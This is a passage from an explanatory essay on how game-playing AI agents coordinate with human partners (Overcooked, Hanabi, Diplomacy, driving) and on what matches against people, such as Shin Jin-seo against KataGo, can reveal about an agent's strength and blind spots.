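| First agent and second agent | 0.4998 | 0 |

Each run has found a perfect plan, but two separately trained agents match about half the time, and neither agent's training score shows this. If a task involves ten independent choices of this kind, they match on all ten about once in a thousand pairings.

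If everyone in a town steps left, an agent can learn this convention from one recorded encounter. It can't learn it through any amount of self-play, because the rules treat left and right alike. Human data is therefore useful here in a way it isn't in a two-player zero-sum game. Alternatively, an agent can prepare for both conventions by training with some partners who step left and others who step right. It can then learn to watch its partner and follow, provided the game leaves time to react.

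### OpenAI Five with human teammates

OpenAI Five seems to contradict this. The event where the agent beat OG also included a match between mixed teams, with two people on each team and copies of the agent controlling the other heroes. OpenAI (2019) reports that the developers had considered a cooperative match at the 2018 world championship but assumed it would need special training, and that the agent's success surprised them. Testers said they felt supported by the agents and learned from them.

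Carroll and colleagues doubt that such matches demonstrate coordination, because a team may benefit simply from having very strong individual players. The exhibition couldn't settle this, since both sides had agents and one side had to win. A better test would pair the same people with different agents of equal individual skill and compare the results. OpenAI's account includes the testers' impressions but no such comparison.

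In Sheever's story, which OpenAI quotes as praise, one of the agent's heroes died trying to help her, apparently acting as if she knew what she was doing, though she says she didn't. The story can also be read as a failure of coordination, since a copy of the agent might have made use of the sacrifice. A team can survive such misunderstandings in Dota 2 because a strong hero can achieve a great deal alone.

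### Overcooked and a model of people

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked because they wanted a game in which coordination is hard to avoid. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns both of them 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens and trained separate agents for each. In one, a barrier divides the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In another, the cooks have to move around a ring without blocking each other.

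The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They trained an imitation policy on each set, using one as a training partner and keeping the other as a stand-in for a human in tests. They then compared several agents:

- One trained by self-play.
- One trained within a population of agents that played together, with copies of the best replacing the worst.
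- One started with self-play and gradually switched to training with the first human model.
- One simply imitated people.

The self-play and population agents scored well with copies of themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match the agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did clearly better. The stand-in's own mistakes don't explain the self-play agent's weaker results with it, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher.

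Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do. In some kitchens, people playing with the agent trained with the human model scored more than pairs of people did.

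The failures resembled those in the corridor game. In the ring kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one. It waited for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the person filled the other.

A human model helps only if it is accurate enough. The imitation policies sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made them move at random when this happened. They also tried a planner that chose its moves using the first human model. When paired with the stand-in, which behaved slightly differently from that model, the planner got caught in loops and could do much worse than one that assumed an optimal partner.

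Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, met a similar problem when they trained agents to cook in unfamiliar kitchens. Agents trained with an ordinary imitation model of humans did worse with simulated human partners than self-play agents did. The researchers then built a new human model by taking a self-play agent's network and adjusting it with human games. Agents trained with this model did best. The model had already learned to cook through self-play, so it only had to learn from the scarce human games how people differ from an efficient cook.

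### Varied partners without human data

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with the imitation policy helped only because it behaves more randomly than a self-play copy and so shows the agent more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because the population agents had also met several partners and still did badly. But agents that train together tend to end up playing alike, so the population may not have offered much variety.

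Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, built a more varied set of partners with a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random start.
2. Save each one at the beginning of training, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score well with partners drawn from this pool.

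Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, and earlier versions of the agents stand in for less skilled partners. Because these partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers tested how much the earlier versions mattered by training another agent with only the 32 finished partners. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game:

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with finished partners only |
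|---|---|---|
| Policy imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent therefore had to practise with partners who played badly or did almost nothing, as well as with experts who followed different conventions. People in the later study often stood still, which fully trained self-play partners rarely do. Increasing the number of partner agents from four to 32 raised the score with the human stand-in from 8.4 to 10.6, but adding more hardly changed it.

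In the main test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Fictitious Co-Play agents delivered significantly more soups with them than agents trained by self-play, by population training or with an imitation model of people. Agents trained with the imitation model again did better than self-play agents. People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents to every alternative, though the preference over agents trained with the imitation model was only just statistically significant.

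This is the best evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without human data, but the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the human-data approach. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps per kitchen and used half of them for the training partner. Carroll and colleagues had recorded about three times as much per kitchen. The agent trained with human data also had only one human model as a partner, while the agent trained without it had a pool of 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a way to do this by training a model of many possible partners on simulated agents and then adjusting it with a small amount of human play.

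A pool of self-play partners can also miss whole styles of play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Self-play partners all cook onion soup because it earns more. A person who dislikes onions may cook tomato soup anyway, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent then ruins it. Adding more self-play runs wouldn't help, since those partners would also learn to cook onion soup.

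*PopGen* (2026) reports a simpler failure with scripted partners, in a version of the game where someone has to start the pot. When its partner filled the pot but never started it, the self-play agent fetched a dish about 22 times a game but never served any soup, because it never started the pot either. With a partner that plated and served, it did almost nothing. Fictitious Co-Play agents also concentrated on plating and were mostly idle when their partner did it instead. An agent trained with the varied partners that *PopGen* proposes put about five onions a game into the pot when its partner plated and served.

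A November 2026 experiment tested Fictitious Co-Play against newer methods with 73 people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the kitchen and the partner during training. They trained six self-play agents across many computer-generated kitchens, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a new agent with all of them. The new agent also learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

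When paired with people in the two kitchens the researchers tested, the new agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and four other methods. It did so without having trained in those kitchens, while Fictitious Co-Play had trained specifically in them. People also rated the new agent more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the agents in the human test had learned from human play, so the experiment does not show whether human data would have helped more.

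Carroll and colleagues suggested that training in many kitchens might make self-play agents more compatible with people, because the agents would need more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that supports this. But in their own experiments, varied surroundings didn't remove conventions. Even after training in many kitchens, some self-play agents tended to go clockwise round the ring and others anticlockwise. In a second game, two agents had to meet at one of two goals. With new goal positions and a new partner, the self-play agent trained on varied positions scored about half as much as the agent that had also trained with varied partners.

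### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi gives partners less chance to adapt, because they can communicate only through a few hints and the cards they play or discard. The players try to build five stacks of five cards, for a maximum of 25 points, and three misplayed cards end the game. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls the private signals that self-play agents develop "handshakes".

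Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a training method that avoids such signals without using human games. They start with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. The players get a reward only if they choose the same lever, and that reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 when it plays with a copy of itself. With a stranger who has also settled on one of the nine at random, it earns an average of only 1/9, because their choices match one time in nine. Strangers do better by choosing the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one they can both identify without talking.

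Other-play reaches this plan by relabelling the game at random for one of the partners during training. The relabelling, $\phi$, exchanges only things that the rules treat alike, such as the nine equal levers or the five colours in Hanabi. The agent looks for the joint policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\bigl[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\bigr].$$

A private agreement to use "blue" as a signal stops working when the partner may see blue as red, but an agreement based on something relabelling doesn't change, such as a card's rank, still works.

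The researchers trained 12 agents with each method and paired agents from different runs. In one variation, the network also predicted whether each of its cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with its training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
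| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four look equally good in the first column. In the second, ordinary self-play scores about a tenth of its score with its training partner.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Three mistakes ended 45% of the games with the other-play agent and 85% of those with the self-play agent. In pairs of games that used the same deck, the other-play agent scored higher in 15, tied in two and scored lower in three. The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start, so scoring well with similar programs did not guarantee scoring well with people.

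Other-play trains agents to avoid an arbitrary choice when a safer plan exists, but it can't teach them which arbitrary choice people have made. In the corridor game, relabelling swaps left and right half the time, so every policy averages 0.5 and training favours neither side. Hu and colleagues also found that some other-play agents still developed secret signals, such as using a hint of any colour to mean that the partner should play the fifth card, because relabelling the colours doesn't change that rule.

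Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents and using "k-level reasoning", in which each level learns to play with the level below it. Neither worked well in their Hanabi tests. Cui and colleagues later got competitive results from k-level reasoning by training all the levels at once, including when the agents played with a computer stand-in for people. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to how Hu and colleagues had trained the levels.

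A larger study weakens the case for other-play as a way to make good teammates. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with two agents each from a set of eight. The other-play agent had the highest average score when paired with unrelated programs, but people rated its teamwork about the same as that of a program with handwritten rules. An agent whose training resembled Fictitious Co-Play also received low ratings. Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained, also without human data, by off-belief learning, which starts from a policy that relies only on what the rules reveal and ignores what a partner's choices might signal.

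The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated an agent (0.35, or 0.20 excluding a program that played at random). People reacted badly to moves that looked plainly wrong, such as playing a card the agent should have known was unplayable. The weak correlation complicates the lesson of the 2020 test, because an agent can raise the team's score without being a partner people like.

Siu and colleagues could not include agents that imitate people because the developers had not released them. A smaller contest included an agent trained with human data. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, recorded 376 of his own decisions and fitted a simple model that predicted 64% of them. He then tuned an agent to play well with the model. With 21 people it had not encountered in training, this agent averaged 16.5 points,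 about four more than an off-belief agent and far more than self-play agents.

The second agent did more than copy its human model. It learned to discard more often so that its partner could discard less, apparently because it was better at judging which cards were safe to lose. The result suggests that a few hundred decisions by one person can be useful, but the agent also relied on other human knowledge. Kantack and other Hanabi players had chosen the 12 features of the game that it considered, including a common human convention about hints.

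### Diplomacy and shifting alliances

Diplomacy combines competition with cooperation. Seven players control European powers and submit their orders at the same time. An attack usually needs the support of other units, so players benefit from helping one another until one of them decides to change sides. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

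A simpler game shows why the two-player guarantee fails with three players. A, B and C share 3 points, and each secretly names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 1.5 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 1. A and B naming each other is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their choice alone. C then gets nothing whatever C does. Any player could be in C's position, so no policy can guarantee more than zero, even though the total is always 3.

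The alliances between A and C and between B and C are equilibria too. An agent in seat A that has learned to join B gets 1.5 when it plays with copies of itself, but nothing when the other players have learned to form the alliance between B and C. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, policies from different equilibria are still safe against each other. With more players, one opponent's mistake may also benefit a third player and leave the agent worse off.

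*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human games or extra rewards. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, so the game's enormous number of possible orders did not prevent self-play from producing a strong agent. In the seven-player game, one DORA agent playing against six agents based on human data did no better than average. When one of the agents based on human data played against six copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin.

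The two results suggest that DORA learned a way of playing that works among its copies but differs sharply from human play. DORA may have been weaker than it could have become with more training, but that alone would not explain why a human-like agent did so badly among copies of DORA. Losing the guarantee doesn't mean that an agent will fail, since self-play without human data can still succeed in games with several players. The paper cites six-player poker as an example.

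*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes Diplodocus, which was trained much like DORA but started from a policy that imitated people. That policy also served as a human anchor throughout training. The anchor's weight, $\lambda$, varied at random, so the agent learned to handle positions from both human-like and more results-driven play and could consider both kinds of move during a match.

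The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, ranging from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus each had a higher average score than every participant who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo-based ranking. Self-play with an anchor therefore did better among people than DORA had done among human-like agents. The comparison isn't controlled, because the opponents differed and the developers had changed how the agent chose moves to explore. Still, the training methods were similar enough that the human starting policy and anchor are the most likely explanation for the difference.

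### Driving with 30 minutes of human data

Drivers have their own goals but share conventions about who waits and how much space to leave. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* measured how much human driving data an agent needs to learn these conventions. Its method, "spiced self-play", builds a human anchor from a small sample of driving and uses it to train a new agent by self-play. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A separate penalty for departing from the anchor worked in the opposite direction from the earlier anchor formula, so it mainly discouraged the agent from neglecting actions that people take.

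Self-play training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving at ten steps per second. The researchers then placed each agent among recorded human traffic in scenarios it had not seen. They called a collision "at fault" if the agent caused it.

| Human driving used | Training method | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
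| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | Imitation, then fine-tuning | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and adding more made little further difference to them. We would expect this if the agent learns to drive through self-play and uses the human data mainly to learn which conventions to follow. However, the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the agent without an anchor, and with only ten minutes of human data, total collisions also rose.

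The collisions that remained were less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour was 23.3% without an anchor and 2.0% with one. The anchored agents also drove more slowly, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for agents without an anchor. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from lower speed, although the researchers also saw the anchored agents leave larger gaps and give way at junctions. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored agents' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, still below the rate for self-play without an anchor.

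The 30-minute figure counts only the driving that the anchor imitated. The simulator also took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from a large collection of recorded human traffic. Human data therefore shaped the situations the agents practised in, even when it was not used as an example of how to drive.

The recorded drivers also follow their original paths whatever the agent does, so they can't brake for it and sometimes hit it from behind. The researchers ran another test with simulated drivers that react by a fixed rule, but neither test includes a person who might misread the agent or adapt to it. Agents trained against the recordings had an even lower at-fault rate in recorded traffic, between 0.2% and 0.3%, but their rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. A low collision rate in recorded traffic may therefore partly reflect how well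 an agent has learned to drive around cars that never respond.

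## What matches against people can and cannot show

A test measures an agent only against whoever takes part in it. Recorded cars that never brake are an extreme example of this limitation, but it also applies to matches against people, which get far more attention than other tests. A win over a champion is good evidence that an agent is strong, though it is easily mistaken for proof that the agent has no serious weakness left. It is weaker evidence of how often the agent would win again, and almost no evidence of how the agent would do against the opponent best able to beat it.

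### Win rate, rating and exploitability

An agent's win rate against a group of people is an average over the opponents in that group. Its exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against it, even if nobody has met that opponent yet. Write $w(\pi,\sigma)$ for the chance that agent $\pi$ beats opponent $\sigma$, in a game without draws where the players swap seats. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, as in the earlier figures for KataGo and OpenAI Five,

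$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = 1 - 2\min_\sigma w(\pi,\sigma).$$

An agent's average result against a group of opponents can't be lower than its worst-case result, so a win rate of $w$ against the group means that exploitability is at least $1-2w$. This bound is useful when the agent loses most of its games. At a win rate of 99%, the bound is −0.98, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. A win rate also sets no upper limit, so an agent that has beaten every opponent it has played can still have an exploitability of 1.

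Suppose two agents each win 99% of their games against the same 10,000 players. The first loses 1% of its games against each player, while the second always beats 9,900 of them and always loses to the other 100, who know a trick. The second agent has an exploitability of 1, and if those 100 players publish the trick, its win rate against the same 10,000 people could fall almost to zero even though the agent hasn't changed.

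Ratings have the same problem. The Elo system predicts that player A beats player B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win about one game in 100,000. But the program that attacks KataGo's cyclic groups ranks as a novice among people, yet it usually beats KataGo. No ratings can fit the cycle that results. A rating system looks for the numbers that best fit all the recorded games, so an opponent that hardly anyone plays barely affects them. KataGo can have an accurate superhuman rating among people and still lose nearly every game to a program that a beginner could beat.

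### How much a few games can establish

OpenAI Five's 2–0 win over OG is limited evidence even of how often it would beat OG. If the agent wins each game independently with probability $p$, it wins both with probability $p^2$, which is below 5% when $p$ is below $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore shows only that the agent would win at least 22% of games against OG, so it doesn't by itself rule out that OG was the better team.

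The same reasoning works for any unbroken run of wins. An agent with a loss rate of $q$ gets through $n$ games without losing with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good once $n$ is above about 20.

| Wins without a loss | Lower bound on the win rate (95% confidence) |
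|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

OpenAI Five won its last 12 listed games against professional teams, which would put its win rate at 78% or more. But it played four different teams and was still training between games, so that figure is an average over different opponents and versions of the agent. A single loss also weakens the bound considerably. Ataraxos lost one of its 20 Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer, which is still compatible with a loss rate of about 22%.

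These bounds use only the score. Anyone who has also watched the games, or knows how the agent did against other strong opponents, can reasonably believe its win rate is much higher than the bound.

Games against the same opponent are often not independent, because an opponent who finds a weakness in one game can use it in the next. Suppose 30 teams each play an agent 100 times and never win. If all 3,000 games were independent, the agent's loss rate would be at most about 0.1%. But if teams win every game when they know a certain trick and none otherwise, the sample size is effectively 30, and as many as 10% of similar teams could know the trick.

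The bounds also apply only to opponents like those in the sample. A thousand wins against randomly chosen ladder players put an upper bound on how often the agent loses to such players, but not on how often it would lose to someone who had spent a month studying it, because nobody in the sample had done that.

### Who plays, and how hard they look

A match can reveal a blind spot only if an opponent happens to find it. Suppose that in each game, a player who experiments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering an agent's weakness. The chance of discovery is about 2% over 20 games, the length of Niemeijer's match, but discovery is almost certain over 7,257 games, the number OpenAI Five played in its public Arena.

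An agent's win rate against people depends partly on whether players share the weaknesses they find. A team that keeps a weakness secret may win a few games while the agent's overall win rate stays above 99%, but if the team posts a recording, hundreds of others can copy the strategy the next day. A public event is therefore more useful if the organisers report who won, when and how, as well as how often. A cluster of similar wins after one player's discovery would be strong evidence of an exploitable weakness, even if they were only a small fraction of the games.

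Players also need to know what they are facing. AlphaStar played anonymously on the StarCraft II ladder, which kept people from treating it as a curiosity but also made it hard for them to study it or share what they learned. Its rank therefore estimates how well it plays against unprepared opponents. ROA-Star's 20-game series come closer to testing how well an agent plays once people adapt to it.

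People can use a program for a long time without finding its weaknesses. Most of the people who used KataGo without noticing its problem with cyclic groups presumably wanted to learn from it, and few had much reason to try absurd ways of beating it.

The stakes of a match affect what people try. Someone playing for a large prize has good reason to choose the safest plan, because most experiments fail. Players in a casual event have less to lose by experimenting, but they may lack the skill to exploit a mistake they notice. An organiser who wants to find blind spots would do better to pay for each new method that repeatedly beats the agent than to offer one large prize for winning a match.

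The rules of a match also affect what its result can show. OG's loss, for example, is weak evidence of how the agent would have handled strategies built on the 100 heroes that the match excluded. And if the developers change a rule shortly before a match, as they did with the couriers in August 2018, a defeat may show only that the agent hasn't finished adjusting.

### Speed, game data and the Grok 5 proposal

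In real-time games, an agent can win through speed and precision while remaining strategically weak. If its reactions add 300 Elo points against an otherwise equal human team and a strategic weakness subtracts 150, it will still win about 70% of its games. With human reactions, the same agent would win about 30%. The Smash Bros. agent, which reacted roughly six times as fast as a person, may have benefited from its speed in this way.

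Access to game data can have a similar effect. OpenAI Five received exact values for quantities such as the distance to each unit, while human players had to judge distances from the screen and could miss something happening at its edge.

A match proposed in November 2025 would have removed some of these advantages. Elon Musk challenged the best human team at League of Legends, a five-against-five game similar to Dota 2, to play Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two constraints. The model could view the game only through a camera aimed at the screen, with no more detail than a person with normal eyesight would see, and it could not react or click faster than a human. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that it would have no direct access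 to the game's code or data feeds.

The speed limit does not specify which human is the standard. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took it to mean average human ability, which would presumably make the model slower than professionals. If the standard were the fastest human reaction, a program could match it on every click for the whole game, which no human can do. A fair limit would have to copy the distribution of human reaction times, and probably human errors in aiming the mouse.

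The constraints would make a win more impressive but a loss harder to interpret. A model that sees the game through a camera might lose because it misread a small icon or processed images too slowly, neither of which would be a strategic blind spot.

The match would also have been a poor test of self-play. Musk said Grok 5 could play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. But a language model learns from text written by people, which probably includes many strategy guides for a game as popular as League of Legends. Unless xAI disclosed how the model had prepared, nobody could tell whether a good plan came from its own experiments or from something a player had written. Even a 3–0 win in a best-of-five series would support a lower bound of only 37% on Grok 5's win rate against that team.

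T1, the South Korean team that had won the 2025 world championship, accepted the challenge. Sheep Esports (2025) also reported that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, had replied "Let's Discuss :)". Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) said that Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026, but in August 2026 SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) described Grok 4.6 as the flagship of the company, by then called SpaceXAI. The match does not appear to have taken place, and no result against T1 had appeared by early December.

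### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo (천, 2026), calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game and notes that he had a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, which is less accurate because Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had already beaten it without a handicap by attacking cyclic groups.

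Shin played Black and had two handicap stones on the board before KataGo's first move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), estimates that this was worth about 17 points. Shin had five hours for each game and 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, so in a game of 290 moves it would compute for at most 48 minutes.

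| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin lost the first game badly after KataGo surprised him with an early move, according to 천 (2026) in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. He had hoped to win all three games, but said that after this defeat he thought winning even one would be difficult.

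Shin changed his approach for the second game, which lasted about four hours and 50 minutes. He opened with the Flying Dagger, the corner opening that early versions of KataGo had misplayed. The Yangcheng report gives a reason other than that weakness: the opening is a long, well-studied sequence that fills a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he would lose. He then found the right move and played the endgame accurately enough to keep part of his lead.

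Before the third game, Shin said he would avoid fights and secure territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Yonhap news agency's coverage, describes a game that followed this plan. KataGo changed its opening, Shin replied solidly, and the middle game passed without a major battle. At move 80, Shin launched an attack that gave him a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory.

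### What a handicap match measures

The difference in strength between two players can be measured in points by having them play many games at different handicaps and finding the handicap at which each wins half the time. Efimenko (2026), in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, an online course on the match, explains that the organisers chose the two-stone handicap and the extra time to make the chances roughly equal. If they had succeeded exactly, Shin would have had a 50% chance of winning the series.

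Three games can't show whether the organisers chose well. Shin won two and lost one, which puts the one-sided 95% bounds on his chance of winning each game at about 14% and 98%. Other evidence makes his two wins more impressive. The Chinese report cites the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* as saying that KataGo had previously won overwhelmingly when it gave professionals two stones. But those games may have had different time limits, and Shin is stronger than most professionals.

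The scores suggest that KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. The Chinese report puts his lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points, and he won by 11.5, so KataGo gained about seven. If he started the second game with the same lead, KataGo gained about 14. The other estimate of the handicap lowers each gain by 1.5 points. Shin won by giving up his lead slowly enough, which takes great skill against such an opponent but doesn't require the opponent to have a blind spot.

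The same report gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. A figure like that comes from a program's evaluation of the position and presumably applies to a game in which both sides play as well as the program. It isn't an estimate of how often a person would win from there, and Shin had lost the first game with the same handicap.

If Shin had won by exploiting a blind spot, KataGo's estimate of its chances would have stayed high until just before a sudden loss, as it does with cyclic groups, and the same trick would have worked in later games, including for much weaker players. None of the reports of Shin's wins describes anything like this. Someone with the game records could check by comparing KataGo's evaluation at each move with that of a much deeper search. A sudden, large disagreement would be worth investigating, but agreement would not rule out a blind spot,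 because both searches rely on the same network, and in some cyclic positions even a billion visits failed to correct the network's mistake.

AlphaZero-style programs can play badly once they are far behind, and the handicap also tested this by starting KataGo far behind in each game. If KataGo had made pointless moves and let Shin win easily, it would have failed to profit from human mistakes. In the second game, at least, it created enough trouble that Shin thought he was losing.

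The match also suggests why strong players might overlook a real weakness. According to the Yangcheng report, when a program leaves one of its unsettled groups alone, a human opponent can be almost sure that it has an answer ready. That is usually a sensible assumption, but KataGo also leaves a cyclic group alone when it wrongly evaluates the group as safe. A player who trusts that evaluation will never attack the group, and so will never discover the error. Shin's plan to avoid fights was a good way to protect a lead, but it made such a discovery even less likely.

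### Other tests

Matches against people are one of several ways to look for blind spots, and each test can miss failures that another would detect.

| Test | Exploitable weakness | Bad play in unfamiliar positions | Failure to profit from mistakes | Failure to cooperate with unfamiliar partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches against people | If someone finds it | In positions that people create | If another agent plays the same people for comparison | No |
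| Trained exploiter | If training finds it | Only in positions the exploiter can bring about | No | No |
| Exact exploitability | Yes, in small games | Only where an opponent can profit | No | No |
| Play with or against unrelated agents | If one of them uses it | In positions those agents create | If some of them play badly | If they play as teammates |
| Trials with human partners | Rarely | In positions that partners create | Rarely | Yes |

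A trained exploiter has an important advantage over a panel of human opponents because one success can settle whether an agent is exploitable. If the exploiter beats a frozen agent in 970 of 1,000 games, the agent has an exploitable weakness, whatever its record against champions. A failed search is much less informative. Tseng and colleagues' defended version of KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against, then lost to a new one. A developer who reports that no exploiter succeeded should therefore also report how many the team tried, how long each trained, and how different their starting points were.

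An exact calculation can find every weakness that a perfect opponent could exploit, but only in a small enough game. That makes it most useful for comparing training methods. If one method leaves agents less exploitable than another in five small games, as Rudolph and colleagues found for policy gradients, it is the more promising choice for a large game. The advantage isn't guaranteed to carry over, because a network has far less to generalise about in a game with a few million situations than in Go.

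Even a complete calculation of an agent's exploitability can't detect a failure to profit from opponents' mistakes, as the uniform player in rock-paper-scissors shows. The simplest test is to play the agent against weak opponents with known faults and compare its winnings with those of a best response to the same opponents.

Matches between unrelated agents are easy to run and can test both competition and teamwork. Matches against OpenAI's Rerun showed how far OpenAI Five was from equilibrium, even though Rerun was not trained specifically to beat it. In Hanabi, pairing agents from separate training runs exposed a failure that did not appear at all when agents played with copies of themselves. But programs trained by similar methods may play in similar ways, so an agent can do well with all of them and still do badly with people, as one of the Hanabi agents did.

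Trials with human partners measure this kind of failure most directly. They can be informative even with few participants if each person tries both agents under the same conditions. In the Hanabi trial, the other-play agent did better than the self-play agent in 15 pairs of games, worse in three and equally well in two. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur less than 1% of the time. Comparing two agents this way takes far fewer games than showing that one of them almost never fails.

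Human partners can also hide an agent's fault by working around it, as people seemed to do with the self-play agents in Overcooked. A trial that records only the team's score may miss the partner's extra effort. Researchers can ask participants how the agent behaved, count collisions and idle time, and compare the first few games with later ones.

None of these tests is very good at finding bad play in positions that nobody normally reaches. Researchers can look for it by giving the agent difficult positions directly, such as the Go problem from 1713, or by using a program that searches for situations the agent handles badly. They then have to check whether those positions could come up in a real game.

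### Why people still belong in the tests

People try tactics that may be missing from a pool of trained opponents. Human players came up with the crouching trick that beat the Smash Bros. agent and the jungle invasions that beat JueWu-SL. An exploiter starting from random play might have needed thousands of games to learn either tactic, and its developers might have ended training before then.

People bring ideas from other games and from watching other players. They can notice that an agent seems to be playing erratically, guess why, and design the next game to test the guess. A program trained by reinforcement learning usually has to try a tactic by chance before it can learn that the tactic works. People are also less likely to share the agent's errors, since they didn't learn from the same games with the same kind of network.

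This advantage has limits, because people also share habits and assumptions. Strong Go players overlooked the ring attack until a trained program found it. Testing against both people and exploiters is useful partly because they tend to overlook different things.

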